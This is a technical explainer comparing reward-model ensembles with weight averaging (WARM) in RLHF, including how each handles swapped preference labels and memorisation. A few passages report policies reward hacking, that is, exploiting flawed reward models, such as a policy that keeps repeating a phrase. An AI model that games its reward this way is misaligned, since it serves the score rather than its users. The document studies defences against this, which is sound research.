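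The five models disagreed much more at the start of PPO when labels were swapped. Their disagreement then grew about 2.5 times when the policy was optimised against the mean, but only about 20% with a disagreement penalty of λ = 0.1. The higher initial disagreement suggests that swapped labels cause errors that differ between training runs, even when every model sees the same swapped labels. This would explain why ensembles helped more with swapped labels than with correct ones.

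An ensemble clearly produced a better policy here, which counts against a broad reading of Ramé and colleagues' claim that prediction ensembles do not make reward models more robust to wrong labels. But Coste and colleagues did not measure memorisation or compare their ensembles with weight averaging, so the narrower claim, that averaging scores does not remove the effect of memorised labels, could still be true.

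The experiment also gives a more practical reason to use ensembles, since a developer could not have picked the safest single model by its loss on held-out pairs. One of the single models with the highest loss did not lead to reward hacking, while others with lower losses did.

Some errors remained under every rule for combining the scores. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained against a single reward model correctly named Seattle-Tacoma, then kept repeating that it was a major hub. The policy trained with the disagreement penalty gave a more varied answer but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, although it is a short drive south. Small reward models are unlikely to have learned the distance, so all five could miss the same mistake.

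### Whether the rule matters

In later experiments with human preference labels, Eisenstein and colleagues found smaller differences between the rules. The mean usually performed best or nearly best. More cautious rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on one summarisation task, but the minimum did worse overall. Ensembles improved more when their members also differed in pretraining.

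Afrin and Shihab compared six rules on problems with checkable answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and five reward models scored them. The researchers used 120 of the problems to fit the rules, 80 to estimate an upper limit on the variance of the combined score's error, and the other 120 for the final test. The results below are for all five models and all 32 answers.

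| Rule | Correct answers selected |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 7.5% |
| CARE (estimates shared influences on the scores) | 9.2% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean minus a disagreement penalty | 10.8% |
| Weights based on how the errors correlate | 10.8% |

On 120 problems, the difference between 10.0% and 10.8% is a single problem, so no rule was clearly better than the plain mean. Using all five models did improve on using one, by 2.8 percentage points when averaged over the five single models (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The ensemble also overstated the quality of the selected answers less. But a perfect selector would have found a correct answer to 36.7% of the problems, so every rule missed most of the available gain.

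The study is too small to settle which rule is best. It used one task and one weak generator, which answered only 3% of items correctly, and it did not vary the number of wrong labels. Best-of-32 selection is also fairly mild optimisation, and in Coste and colleagues' experiments the rules differed most under PPO.

Averaging can also give some models more weight than others. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents to walk and handle objects, using preferences from 100 programmed labellers. Some labellers were short-sighted or chose partly at random, and each had its own error rate of up to 20%. Each reward model first turned its input into a probability distribution, and training pulled that distribution towards a fixed standard one. A model whose distribution stayed close to the standard had learned little about the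 input, so it got a low weight. On a walking task, the only task for which the researchers reported this comparison, training was much steadier with these weights than with plain averaging.

Weighting models by confidence is risky because a confident model may be wrong. A model that has memorised a swapped label may be more confident about similar responses than one that has not, and would then count for more. Weighting also does not reliably improve on the plain mean. In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues combined two reward models built on different base models. On benchmarks with images, the plain mean scored 82.6%, compared with 81.2% for weighting by accuracy and 80.4% for weighting by confidence. On text benchmarks, the mean scored 80.7% and both weighted versions scored under 78%.

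### Adding more models

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, a policy optimised against their mean score approaches the policy that the true reward would produce. Unbiased means that the models' errors on every response average out to zero over many training runs. The proof also assumes that training runs are independent draws from the same process, that scores have a fixed maximum size, and that the policy is the best possible one under a KL penalty. The expected gap in true reward between the two policies shrinks at a rate of 1/√J or faster, where J is the number of reward models, so halving the guaranteed upper bound on the gap takes four times as many models.

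The guarantee is of little help in deciding how many models are enough, because its constant can grow as fast as e^(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest possible score and β is the strength of the KL penalty. With M = 3, that expression is about 400 for β = 1 and over 300,000 for β = 0.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test the result on real ensembles.

If the models share a bias, the policy still converges at the same rate, but to the policy that is best for the biased score. Reward models trained on the same swapped labels can easily share a bias. If those labels make the average run overrate certain responses, averaging over more runs estimates that error more precisely but does not remove it.

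## Averaging the weights of several reward models

A prediction ensemble of ten reward models has to run all ten on every response the policy writes. Weight averaging also needs ten training runs, but it merges the results into a single network before any scoring begins. If φ₁, …, φ_M are the weights of M trained reward models, the merged model has the weights

φ̄ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M,

so each of its parameters is the mean of the M values in that position.

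The idea comes from image classification. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) averaged the weights of a single network from several points late in training, a method they named stochastic weight averaging. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the weights of networks from separate fine-tuning runs. Ramé and colleagues then applied this second approach to reward models and called it Weight Averaged Reward Models (WARM).

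### The WARM procedure

1. Start from an SFT checkpoint of a pretrained language model.
2. Give it the usual scoring layer, and train only that layer while all the other weights stay frozen. This is called linear probing. Every reward model starts with the same probed layer.
3. Launch M separate training runs on the same preference pairs, now updating all the weights with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The runs see the pairs in different orders, with slightly different training settings and sometimes different SFT checkpoints as starting points.
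4. Average the M final sets of weights and use the result as an ordinary reward model.

Ramé and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a large language model instead of humans to label preferences. In their main experiments, they trained ten models for 10,000 steps each and averaged the weights of the M models that were most accurate on a test set. Choosing models this way slightly inflates their accuracy on that test set, but it does so equally for weight averaging and for an ensemble of the same models.

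The second step protects the network's features, the internal numbers that the output layer turns into a score. If the output layer starts with random weights, the first updates change the features to suit those random weights. Coste and colleagues gave each model in their ensembles its own random output layer. The variety this adds is harmless when a developer only averages scores, but it can make the runs' weights diverge.

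### Why averaging could be expected to fail

A network's score is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging two good sets of weights can produce a bad model. This can happen even when two networks differ only in the order of their hidden units. Suppose a tiny reward model has two hidden units. In network A, the first unit detects correct answers and the second detects rambling, and the output layer gives them weights of +1 and −1. Network B is the same except that the two units are swapped, along with their output weights. For any response, the two networks give the same score, so averaging their scores in an ensemble changes nothing. But averaging their parameters produces two identical units, each half a detector of correctness and half a detector of rambling, with output weights of zero, so the merged model scores every response at 0.

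Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that a network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^L such equivalent arrangements. A single hidden layer of ten units has about 3.6 million. Nothing makes networks trained from different random starts settle on the same arrangement, so naively averaging their weights usually produces a network that performs badly.

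Fine-tuned models avoid this because pretraining has already given each unit a role, and fine-tuning changes the weights too little to reassign it. Song and Zheng also give a bound that shows why small changes matter:

loss(φ̄) − ½[loss(φ₁) + loss(φ₂)] ≤ (K/8) ‖φ₁ − φ₂‖²,

where K limits how sharply the loss can curve and ‖φ₁ − φ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Halving the distance cuts the worst possible penalty to a quarter. The bound only limits the damage, and the averaged model may well do better than both originals.

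Averaging the weights of two networks does not always work, even if they started from the same random weights. Wortsman and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Frankle and colleagues, who trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random weights and changed only the order of the data. On a large image dataset, the network made by averaging a pair's weights did no better than guessing. When the two runs shared the first part of their training, averaging did not reduce accuracy. Pretraining can be thought of as a very long period of shared training.

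### Linear mode connectivity

The property that makes averaging safe is linear mode connectivity. Ramé and colleagues state it for two reward models as

Acc((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ) Acc(φ₁) + λ Acc(φ₂) for every λ from 0 to 1,

where Acc is the share of test pairs on which the model scores the preferred response at least as high as the other. If the two models are right on 75% and 77% of pairs, their equal average must be right on at least 76%. Some researchers define the property by the loss instead. In Song and Zheng's version, the loss anywhere on the line between the models must not rise above that of the worse one by more than a small tolerance. That is a weaker kind of requirement, since it allows the average to be as bad as the worse model.

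Neither version is guaranteed, so this has to be checked. Ramé and colleagues interpolated between pairs of reward models, moving λ from 0 to 1, and measured accuracy on 92,000 comparisons of summaries. The comparisons were out of distribution, because GPT-3 variants had written the training summaries and a mixture of PaLM policies wrote the test ones. The pairs were two checkpoints from one run, two runs that differed only in data order, two runs with different learning rates, and two runs from different SFT checkpoints. The interpolated models' accuracy was above the straight line between the original two accuracies, most clearly when the pair was more diverse and less so for two checkpoints from one run.

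The gains were small, with all the accuracies between roughly 75.8% and 76.5%. With 92,000 comparisons, the sampling error of each accuracy is about 0.14 points, so a gain of half a point is probably real, but it would hardly justify averaging if accuracy were the only benefit. Checking pairs of models also doesn't guarantee that an average of ten will work.

Connectivity can fail even after shared pretraining. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained image model, 72 times with randomly chosen settings. The average of all 72 networks reached 79.97% on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, compared with 80.38% for the best single network. This was mainly because high learning rates moved some networks too far from the others. A "greedy" average, which added one network at a time and kept it only if accuracy on held-out images did not fall, reached 81.03%. On five test sets with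 unusual images, the average of all 72 did best, at 51.45%, compared with 50.75% for the greedy average and 47.83% for the best single network. Ramé and colleagues suggest that greedy selection could improve WARM too, but they did not try it.

### How the averaged model relates to the ensemble

Take one prompt and one response, and write r(φ) for the score as a function of the weights. Let Δᵢ = φᵢ − φ̄ be the deviation of run i from the average. If the deviations are small,

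r(φᵢ) ≈ r(φ̄) + gᵀΔᵢ + ½ ΔᵢᵀHΔᵢ,

where g holds the first derivatives of the score with respect to the weights and H the second derivatives, both taken at φ̄. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so the terms in g cancel when we average the M scores. What remains is

ensemble score − score of the averaged model ≈ ½ × mean of ΔᵢᵀHΔᵢ.

Izmailov and colleagues derived this cancellation for classifiers. The predictions of two runs differ in proportion to the distance between their weights, whereas those of the ensemble and the averaged model differ only in proportion to the square of that distance.

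A model with two weights illustrates this. Its score is w × v, where w is how strongly a hidden unit picks up some feature and v is how much that unit counts in the output. If one run ends with w = v = 1.2 and another with w = v = 0.8, their scores are 1.44 and 0.64. The ensemble gives 1.04 and the averaged weights give 1.00. If the runs end at 1.1 and 0.9 instead, their scores are 1.21 and 0.81, the ensemble gives 1.01 and the averaged weights again give 1.00. Halving the distance between the runs' weights halves the disagreement between their scores, from 0.80 to 0.40, but cuts the gap between the two methods to a quarter, from 0.04 to 0.01.

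The averaged model can also score higher than the ensemble. If one run has w = 1.2 and v = 0.8 and the other has the reverse, both score 0.96 and so does their ensemble, but the averaged model still scores 1.00. So neither method always gives the higher score. For small deviations, the two methods should rank two responses differently mainly when the responses are nearly tied, because the ranking changes only if the second-order terms for the two responses differ by more than the gap between their scores.

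### The frozen-features case

Now suppose the developer trains only the output layer, as in the second step of WARM, and never updates the rest of the network. The score is then vᵀf, where f is the list of features, the same in every run, and v is the output layer's weights. Averaging gives

mean of (vᵢᵀf) = (mean of vᵢ)ᵀf.

Here the ensemble and the averaged model give every response the same score, however far apart the runs end up, even if someone has swapped a quarter of the training labels. If an averaged model memorises fewer wrong labels than an ensemble, as Ramé and colleagues claim, the difference must come from the non-linear part of the model, where fine-tuning changes the features.

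The same algebra applies to a kind of ensemble that saves compute by giving one shared network several linear output layers. The mean of those layers' outputs equals the output of a single layer with their averaged weights, so the extra layers are useful only for measuring disagreement or for rules such as taking the minimum. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a reward model merged from several expert components, mentions this design among existing defences against reward hacking. It also cites an earlier comparison, which found that ensembles using LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a network's existing weight matrices, resist reward hacking better than ensembles of linear layers.

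It is tempting to explain the success of weight averaging by saying that the runs all lie in one bowl-shaped valley of the loss, with the average near the bottom. Wortsman and colleagues show why that is incomplete. For an equal average of two models, their approximation becomes

loss of averaged model − loss of ensemble ≈ ⅛ (V − C).

C is the curvature of the loss along the line between the two models, so a bowl-shaped loss favours weight averaging. But V always favours the ensemble. For preference pairs, V is the average of p(1 − p)d², where p is the averaged model's predicted probability that the first response is preferred and d is the difference between the two models' score gaps. V is small when the models nearly agree or the averaged model is confident. With frozen features, the loss is still bowl-shaped, but V equals C, so neither method has an advantage.

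### How close the two methods are in practice

Ramé and colleagues' accuracy curves for weight averaging and the ensemble nearly coincide on the 92,000 out-of-distribution comparisons, with weight averaging slightly ahead. This doesn't establish that the two methods make the same predictions, because two models can be right equally often while making different mistakes. Izmailov and colleagues compared individual predictions for an image classifier with 100 classes. The averaged network was a good but imperfect approximation of the ensemble. The two chose the same class for 95.3% of the images, while consecutive networks in the ensemble agreed on at most 87.3%.

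In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models that lie further apart. They used value models, which predict the reward of a complete response from an unfinished one and can therefore steer a language model token by token. Each value model had a different objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, but all came from the same pretrained model. When they interpolated the weights of two value models, the reward of the resulting text mostly stayed above the straight line between the rewards obtained with the two originals. A few points fell below that line when one objective was faithful summaries and the other was summaries that people prefer.

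They then compared averaged value models with ensembles. Their overall measure is hypervolume, the area covered by the reward combinations a method can reach, so higher is better. An explicit value model learns to predict the reward directly, while an implicit one derives it from how reinforcement learning changed a policy's probabilities.

| Objectives | Type of value model | Ensemble | Averaged weights | Difference |
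|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | Explicit | 7.175 | 7.036 | −1.9% |
| Helpful and humorous | Explicit | 10.952 | 10.088 | −7.9% |
| Faithful and preferred summaries | Explicit | 2.582 | 2.501 | −3.1% |
| Helpful and harmless | Implicit | 7.118 | 7.022 | −1.3% |
| Helpful and humorous | Implicit | 9.647 | 9.614 | −0.3% |
| Faithful and preferred summaries | Implicit | 2.636 | 2.676 | +1.5% |

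Xie and colleagues call the averaged model a reliable substitute for the ensemble. That is fair for the implicit models, but a loss of nearly 8% on one task is not trivial. Models with different objectives should also be further apart than WARM's runs, so a larger gap is unsurprising. The experiment evaluated text that the value models helped produce, so it gives little evidence of how often an averaged reward model would rank two finished responses correctly.

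Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) made a third comparison by training policies. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, they repeated the whole RLHF process four times, collecting new preference pairs from the latest policy in each round. They combined the reward models from all the rounds so far by averaging either their scores or their weights. The two methods produced policies that scored about equally on a larger "gold" reward model, with significant differences only at middling KL divergences. But neither method clearly improved on using the newest reward model alone, and training one reward model on the pairs from every round worked better than both. The reward models were small, with 70 million parameters in this comparison, and were trained on different data, so this is not a direct test of WARM.

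### What each method costs

Both methods need M training runs, but the averaged model takes less memory and computation to use. A reward model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so an ensemble of ten needs about 140 gigabytes and ten evaluations of every response. The averaged model needs about 14 gigabytes and one evaluation. Xie and colleagues nearly halved the total running time by merging their value models, even though the language model still had to run. The computation that ensembles require also limits the evidence about them. When training policies, Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of up to ten reward models but used only two in the ensemble, for computational reasons.

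In return, the developer gives up the models' separate scores, and so can no longer detect when they disagree about a response, take the minimum score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement. Those two scoring rules helped under PPO in Coste and colleagues' experiments but added little to the plain mean in later ones, so the loss may be small. A developer who keeps the original models could still run them on a small sample of responses to monitor disagreement. Wortsman and colleagues compared weight averaging with ensembling on 20 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and found that weight averaging did not improve the calibration of the predicted probabilities, as ensembling usually does.

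Weight averaging also restricts which models a developer can combine. The networks need the same architecture, and in practice the same pretraining, because otherwise their hidden units don't correspond. An ensemble can include any model that returns a score. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles improved more when their members differed in pretraining, but weight averaging in practice excludes that variety. Models whose weights are close enough to average are also more likely to share the same errors.

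## Why averaged weights may memorise fewer wrong labels

Averaging scores and averaging weights work about equally well on unfamiliar responses, so if one of them produces a better reward model, the most likely reason is that they respond differently to wrong labels. Ramé and colleagues support their claim that averaged weights memorise fewer wrong labels with an experiment on swapped labels and a short mathematical argument. The difference they found is consistent but small, and the argument relies on assumptions that fit fine-tuned reward models poorly.

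### An experiment with swapped labels

The experiment used summaries of about 123,000 Reddit posts. PaLM-L, a large Google language model, labelled each pair of summaries by choosing the better one. It reasoned step by step before answering and judged every pair in both orders, so that any bias towards the first summary would cancel out. Ramé and colleagues kept about 5% of the data for validation and swapped a random 25% of the training labels. They then trained several reward models and combined them two at a time, once by averaging their scores and once by averaging their weights.

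One AI model supplied all the labels in this dataset, so there were no conflicts between different people's preferences. The label swaps also did not depend on what the summaries contained. The experiment therefore tests resistance to arbitrary errors, not to shortcuts or differences in taste.

In the main example, the two reward models differed only in the order of their training data. The table gives the approximate range of accuracies for the two models and their combinations.

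| Pairs used for the test | Range of accuracies | Averaged weights compared with the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | 45–49% | Lower |
| Training pairs with correct labels | 89.4–90.2% | Slightly lower |
| New pairs from the same source | 76.6–77.8% | Similar or slightly higher |
| Out-of-distribution pairs | 70.8–71.6% | Higher |

On the swapped pairs, accuracy means agreement with the wrong label, so lower is better and a perfect reward model would score 0%. A model that had memorised nothing would rank these pairs correctly as often as new ones, about 77% of the time. It would therefore score about 23%, roughly half what these models scored.

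*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) suggests measuring memorisation by how much a model's predictions depend on the label it saw, given the true answer. A rough version of this measure is the gap in accuracy between correctly labelled training pairs and those with swapped labels. The models ranked about 90% of the correctly labelled pairs correctly, but only about 53% of the swapped ones. Because the swaps were random, the two groups were equally hard to judge, so the 37-point gap must come from the labels. Averaging weights instead of scores narrows the gap by a few points.

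Across all comparisons Ramé and colleagues plotted, the averaged model's accuracy ranged from about six points below the ensemble's to about two points above it. The largest differences were on the swapped pairs. The paper describes weight averaging as "far better" on out-of-distribution pairs, but in the main example the accuracies on those pairs are all within 0.8 points of each other.

Training settings seem to matter more than how the models are combined. In eight further combinations of two models, agreement with the swapped labels ranged from about 32% to 57%. The learning rate and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) varied between runs, which probably explains most of that range. The runs were also long, at 10,000 steps of 128 pairs each. That is 1.28 million pairs, or about ten passes over the data unless the dataset contains many pairs per post. A developer who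 makes the usual single pass should see much less memorisation, so weight averaging would have less to remove.

### Why a rarely learned feature counts for less

Ramé and colleagues explain the result by adapting a model from *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a study of image classifiers that rely on incidental features such as the background of a photo. They treat a reward model as a set of feature detectors followed by an output layer that gives each feature a weight.

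Suppose that a training run learns to detect feature j with probability p. Let f equal 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The output layer gives the feature a weight only if there is something to read, so that weight is also proportional to f. If s is the strength of the feature, it contributes

f × f × s

to the score. Since f is either 0 or 1, f × f equals f, and a single run contributes s with probability p and nothing otherwise.

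An ensemble multiplies each run's detector by its output weight and then averages the products. Over many runs, the feature's contribution approaches ps. Weight averaging instead averages the detectors and the output weights separately, and the merged network multiplies the two means. Each mean approaches p, so the contribution approaches p²s.

Under weight averaging, a feature that 95% of runs learn keeps 95% of the weight it has in the ensemble, while a feature that 30% of runs learn keeps only 30%. If nearly all runs learn the features that track quality, but only some learn those that fit swapped labels, weight averaging gives the quality features a larger share of the total weight than the ensemble does.

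With a finite number of runs the effect is weaker. If k of M runs learn the feature, the ensemble weights it by k/M and the averaged model by (k/M)². The expected value of (k/M)² is

p² + p(1 − p)/M.

For one run this equals p. For two runs it equals (p + p²)/2, halfway between the ensemble and the limit, so an experiment that merges two models can show only half of the predicted difference. Merging ten would show 90% of it.

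Lin and colleagues give the two-model case in another form. A feature that both models learned counts twice as much in an ensemble as a feature that only one learned, and four times as much in the averaged model.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical pair with swapped labels, the truly better response has higher general quality, which a run learns to reward with probability 0.95 and strength 1. The worse response happens to contain an odd phrase, and with probability 0.3 a run fits the wrong label by rewarding that phrase with strength 4. Quality counts as negative and the phrase as positive, so a positive total means following the wrong label.

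For a large ensemble, the total is −0.95 + 0.3 × 4 = −0.95 + 1.20 = 0.25, so the ensemble follows the wrong label. For many averaged runs, the total is −0.95² + 0.3² × 4 = −0.90 + 0.36 = −0.54, so the averaged model ranks the pair correctly. The next table shows how the expected total for the averaged model changes with the number of runs.

| Runs averaged | Quality | Phrase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
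| 1 | −0.95 | 1.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.93 | 0.78 | −0.15 |
| 6 | −0.91 | 0.50 | −0.41 |
| 10 | −0.91 | 0.44 | −0.46 |
| No limit | −0.90 | 0.36 | −0.54 |

These are averages over many possible sets of runs, and a particular set can behave differently. If two runs both learn quality but only one learns the phrase, the averaged model scores quality and the phrase at 1 each, a tie. The ensemble scores the phrase at 2 and gets the pair wrong.

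The large ensemble also does worse here than a typical single run. A single run follows the wrong label only if it has learned the phrase, which happens about 30% of the time. The ensemble always follows it, because the minority of runs that reward the phrase do so strongly enough to outweigh the rest. This result depends on the strength of 4. Below about 3.2, both the ensemble and the averaged model rank the pair correctly, and above about 10, both rank it incorrectly.

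Weight averaging can even correct a wrong label that every run has memorised, if the runs memorised it in different ways. Suppose two runs both learn to reward quality with strength 1, and each also rewards a different phrase in the worse response with strength 1.5. Both runs score the worse response 0.5 higher, so the mean of their scores does too. In the averaged model, each phrase has a strength of 1.5 × ¼ = 0.375. The two phrases together add 0.75, which is less than the 1 for quality, so the better response scores higher.

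If two reward models both rank a preference pair wrongly, averaging their scores cannot correct the ranking, because both favour the same wrong response. With three or more possible answers, two models can be wrong in different ways, and their average can be right. Lin and colleagues describe a photo of a brown-furred dog on grass. One classifier gives 0.4 to dog and 0.6 to cow because of the grass, and another gives 0.4 to dog and 0.6 to camel because of the fur. Their average is 0.4 for dog and 0.3 for each of the others, so the ensemble correctly chooses dog.

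### How well the assumptions fit

The argument assumes that features don't overlap: in mathematical terms, they are orthogonal. This is unrealistic but may not matter much. If two features overlap, each method's score gains a term for the combination. As long as runs learn the two features independently, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both methods weight that term by p₁p₂, and the difference between them stays the same. (This keeps the simple output weights of the original argument. With overlapping features, training would adjust them.)

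On-off learning is a bigger problem. Let a be how strongly a run detects a feature and b the weight its output layer gives that feature. The ensemble uses mean(a × b), while the averaged model uses mean(a) × mean(b). The difference is the covariance of a and b across runs, which is large only if runs that detect the feature more strongly also give it much more weight. On-off learning guarantees this because a and b are either both present or both absent in each run.

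Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network that already detects many features. Suppose it detects an odd phrase with strength 1, but the output layer ignores it. In 30% of runs, training raises the detection to 1.2 and the output weight from 0 to 0.2, and the other runs change neither. The phrase then adds 0.3 × 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.072 to the ensemble's score and 1.06 × 0.06 ≈ 0.064 to the averaged model's. That is 88% of the ensemble's figure, compared with 30% if both the detection and the output weight had started at zero. Lin and colleagues' analysis of a two-layer network leads to the same conclusion. Close to the pretrained weights, the two methods differ mainly by the product of the changes to the two layers, which is tiny when both changes are small. On this version of the argument, a gap of a few points is about what we should expect.

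The formula for the output weights also assumes unlimited training data, which rules out the memorisation that the argument is meant to explain. With unlimited data and random swaps, no phrase could predict which labels are wrong. Lin and colleagues say that fitting label noise plays no part in their setting. In Ramé and colleagues' version, every feature points towards the correct label, so neither method could make a mistake. Ramé and colleagues introduce features that fit wrong labels only when interpreting the result. The worked example above also departs from their setting, because it includes a phrase that opposes quality. The p² argument is therefore a reasonable analogy for memorisation, but it does not prove anything about swapped labels.

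The argument depends most on the assumption that the cues fitting wrong labels vary between runs. Ramé and colleagues assert that they do, but every run trains on the same swapped pairs, and some of those pairs may be easy for any run to memorise. The accuracies in the main example suggest that each run memorised about 31% of the swapped pairs, if it treated the rest like new ones (0.31 + 0.69 × 0.23 ≈ 0.47). Two runs would have memorised about 10% of the swapped pairs in common if they memorised independently, but could have all 31% in common if they found the same pairs easy. Overall accuracy cannot distinguish these cases, and a pair-by-pair count of which wrong labels each run fitted is missing. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization* similarly warns that averaging predictions before computing statistics hides differences between the individual outputs.

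Longer training pushes p towards 1. In *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), image classifiers eventually fitted nearly all their training labels, including the corrupted ones, at every level of noise tested. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks trained on arithmetic quickly reached 100% accuracy on their training data and memorised the wrong labels faster than the correct ones. If 98% of runs learn a wrong cue, then p is 0.98 and p² is 0.96, so the choice of method hardly matters. However, two networks can fit the same wrong label using different features, so the fact that every network memorises a label does not by itself show that they share a cue.

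### What merged models forget

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) provide more direct evidence on shared and unshared cues. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added shortcuts to part of the training data. In each shortcut, artificial tokens indicated the label by a rule, such as which of two tokens came first.

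Interpolating between two models with different shortcuts preserved accuracy on ordinary reviews, but neither shortcut worked around the midpoint. When both models had learned the same shortcut, the merged model kept it with a small loss of accuracy. Merging six models, each with a different shortcut, brought accuracy on the shortcuts close to chance and slightly raised accuracy on ordinary reviews.

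The researchers also measured which weights each behaviour relied on and how much these overlapped between models, where 1 means that two models rely on the same weights to the same degree. For the ordinary task, the overlap was 0.81 and 0.77 in two pairs of models. For the shortcuts that the models did not share, it was 0.69 and 0.68. This fits the idea that averaging preserves what different runs store in the same weights, though the difference is modest.

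The results agree with the p² argument but do not show that weight averaging forgets more than an ensemble would. Zaman and colleagues compared the merged model with the separate models and with a model trained on all the data, but not with an ensemble. If one of six models has learned a shortcut, the shortcut would have a sixth of its original effect in an ensemble and a thirty-sixth in the averaged model. Either might be too little to determine a label, so an ensemble might have forgotten the shortcut too.

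Their experiment on memorised text raises a more serious objection to the explanation of WARM. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on sets of 3,000 news articles, 1,000 of which were in every set. They then used a ratio to compare the likelihoods that the original GPT-2 and the fine-tuned models assigned to each article. A ratio of 1 means that fine-tuning made no difference, and a lower ratio means more memorisation.

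| Models merged | Articles that one model saw | Articles that every model saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Merging models removed much of the memory of an article that only one of them had seen, but almost none of the memory of an article they had all seen. WARM's reward models all see the same swapped pairs, so by analogy, merging would probably remove almost none of their memory of the wrong labels.

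The GPT-2 result may not carry over to wrong labels, because an article is hundreds of words long and pulls every model's weights in much the same direction, while a single wrong label can be fitted in many ways. Ramé and colleagues did find some reduction with a common dataset, which supports this explanation, though its small size suggests that much of the memorisation was shared. The degree of memorisation is a weaker explanation. The GPT-2 models had memorised the articles thoroughly after ten passes, whereas the reward models had memorised only about a third of the swapped labels. But after five passes, when the separate GPT-2 models had memorised less, merging three of them left the common articles at 0.40, the same as before.

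Knowledge that only some models have can survive weight averaging. Lee and Ngo (2025), in *On Defining Neural Averaging*, fine-tuned 30 image classifiers on photos from ten classes, each on only five of the classes. The best single classifier was right on 49.65% of test images, about the most possible with half the classes missing. A plain average of all the classifiers' weights reached 96.64%. The average still reached 84.77% with three classes per classifier and 61.18% with two.

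This result is compatible with the p² argument because all ten classes were about equally common among the classifiers. Averaging therefore weakened them all to a similar degree and left the order of the scores mostly intact. Averaging puts a feature at a disadvantage only when it competes with one that more runs have learned. Lee and Ngo also found that merged models, built with a more general form of averaging, did better on the original training images than on new ones (98.58% versus 97.09% for the classifiers with five classes each). Some memory of the training data evidently survives merging. None of their labels were deliberately wrong, so the experiment does not show whether memorised errors survive equally well.

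### Wrong cues that every run learns, and true cues that few do

If every run learns a wrong cue, p = 1 and weight averaging leaves the cue at full strength. The cue can even gain influence relative to other features, because averaging weakens those that some runs don't learn. Suppose quality again has p = 0.95 and strength 1, and a worse but longer response benefits from a length bias with p = 1 and strength 0.93. The ensemble scores quality at 0.95 and length at 0.93, so it ranks the pair correctly. The averaged model scores them at 0.90 and 0.93, so it ranks the pair incorrectly. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model relies mainly on summary length, WARM will probably do so too.

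Lin and colleagues showed that the benefit of ordinary prediction ensembles depends heavily on whether their members rely on different cues. They surrounded handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches. In training, each patch's colour always matched the digit. In one test, each patch had a 0.8 probability of being given a random colour instead. Single networks were right 49% of the time, ensembles of two 56%, and ensembles of sixteen 65%, because different networks relied on different patches. When all 32 patches in an image had the same colour, leaving only one cue to learn, accuracy was about 28% for both single networks and ensembles of sixteen.

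So an ensemble can also dilute cues that vary between runs, and it is too strong to say that it merely memorises wrong labels. The p² argument is about how much more weight averaging dilutes those cues. Lin and colleagues didn't test averaged weights on this task, but they did compare weight averaging with ensembling in simulations where two models each learned 20 incidental features and a few true ones. When one model learned 5 true features, the other learned 4, and they shared no features, both methods reached 97.8% accuracy. When both learned 5 true features and shared 4 of them and 1 incidental feature, weight averaging reached 99.9% and the ensemble 98.9%.

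Lin and colleagues conjecture that separate training runs are usually more likely to learn the same true features than the same incidental ones, because a task has few true features and many incidental ones. This is plausible for animals in photos, but less obvious for preference pairs, where length and formatting are among the easiest things for any run to learn and correctness is among the hardest.

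The same arithmetic can therefore lead weight averaging to the wrong ranking. Suppose that 30% of runs learn to detect a subtle factual error, with strength 4, while 95% learn to reward a fluent style, with strength 1. The worse response is fluent but contains the error. This reuses the worked example's numbers with the roles reversed, so the ensemble now ranks the pair correctly by 0.25 and the averaged model ranks it wrongly by 0.54. Weight averaging favours features that most runs learn and downweights rare ones, whether they are right or wrong.

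### Whether depth strengthens the effect

A real reward model has many layers, and Ramé and colleagues suggest that with L layers the averaged model would weight a feature by p to the power L. They reason that a feature has to pass through every layer to affect the score, so averaging would weaken it at each one.

Taken literally, this predicts far too strong an effect. With ten layers, a feature that 95% of runs learn would keep about 60% of its strength, and one that 30% of runs learn would keep about six millionths. Even with two runs, the averaged model would lose practically everything that only one of them had memorised, because each such cue would have a weight of (½)^10, or about 0.001, compared with ½ in the ensemble.

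For a rough estimate of this effect in the swap experiment, suppose two runs each memorised 31% of the swapped pairs independently. About 43% of the pairs would then be memorised by only one run. If the ensemble follows the wrong label on half of those, and the averaged model treats them like unseen pairs and follows the wrong label on 23%, the gap between the two methods would be about 12 points across all swapped pairs, twice the largest difference Ramé and colleagues plotted.

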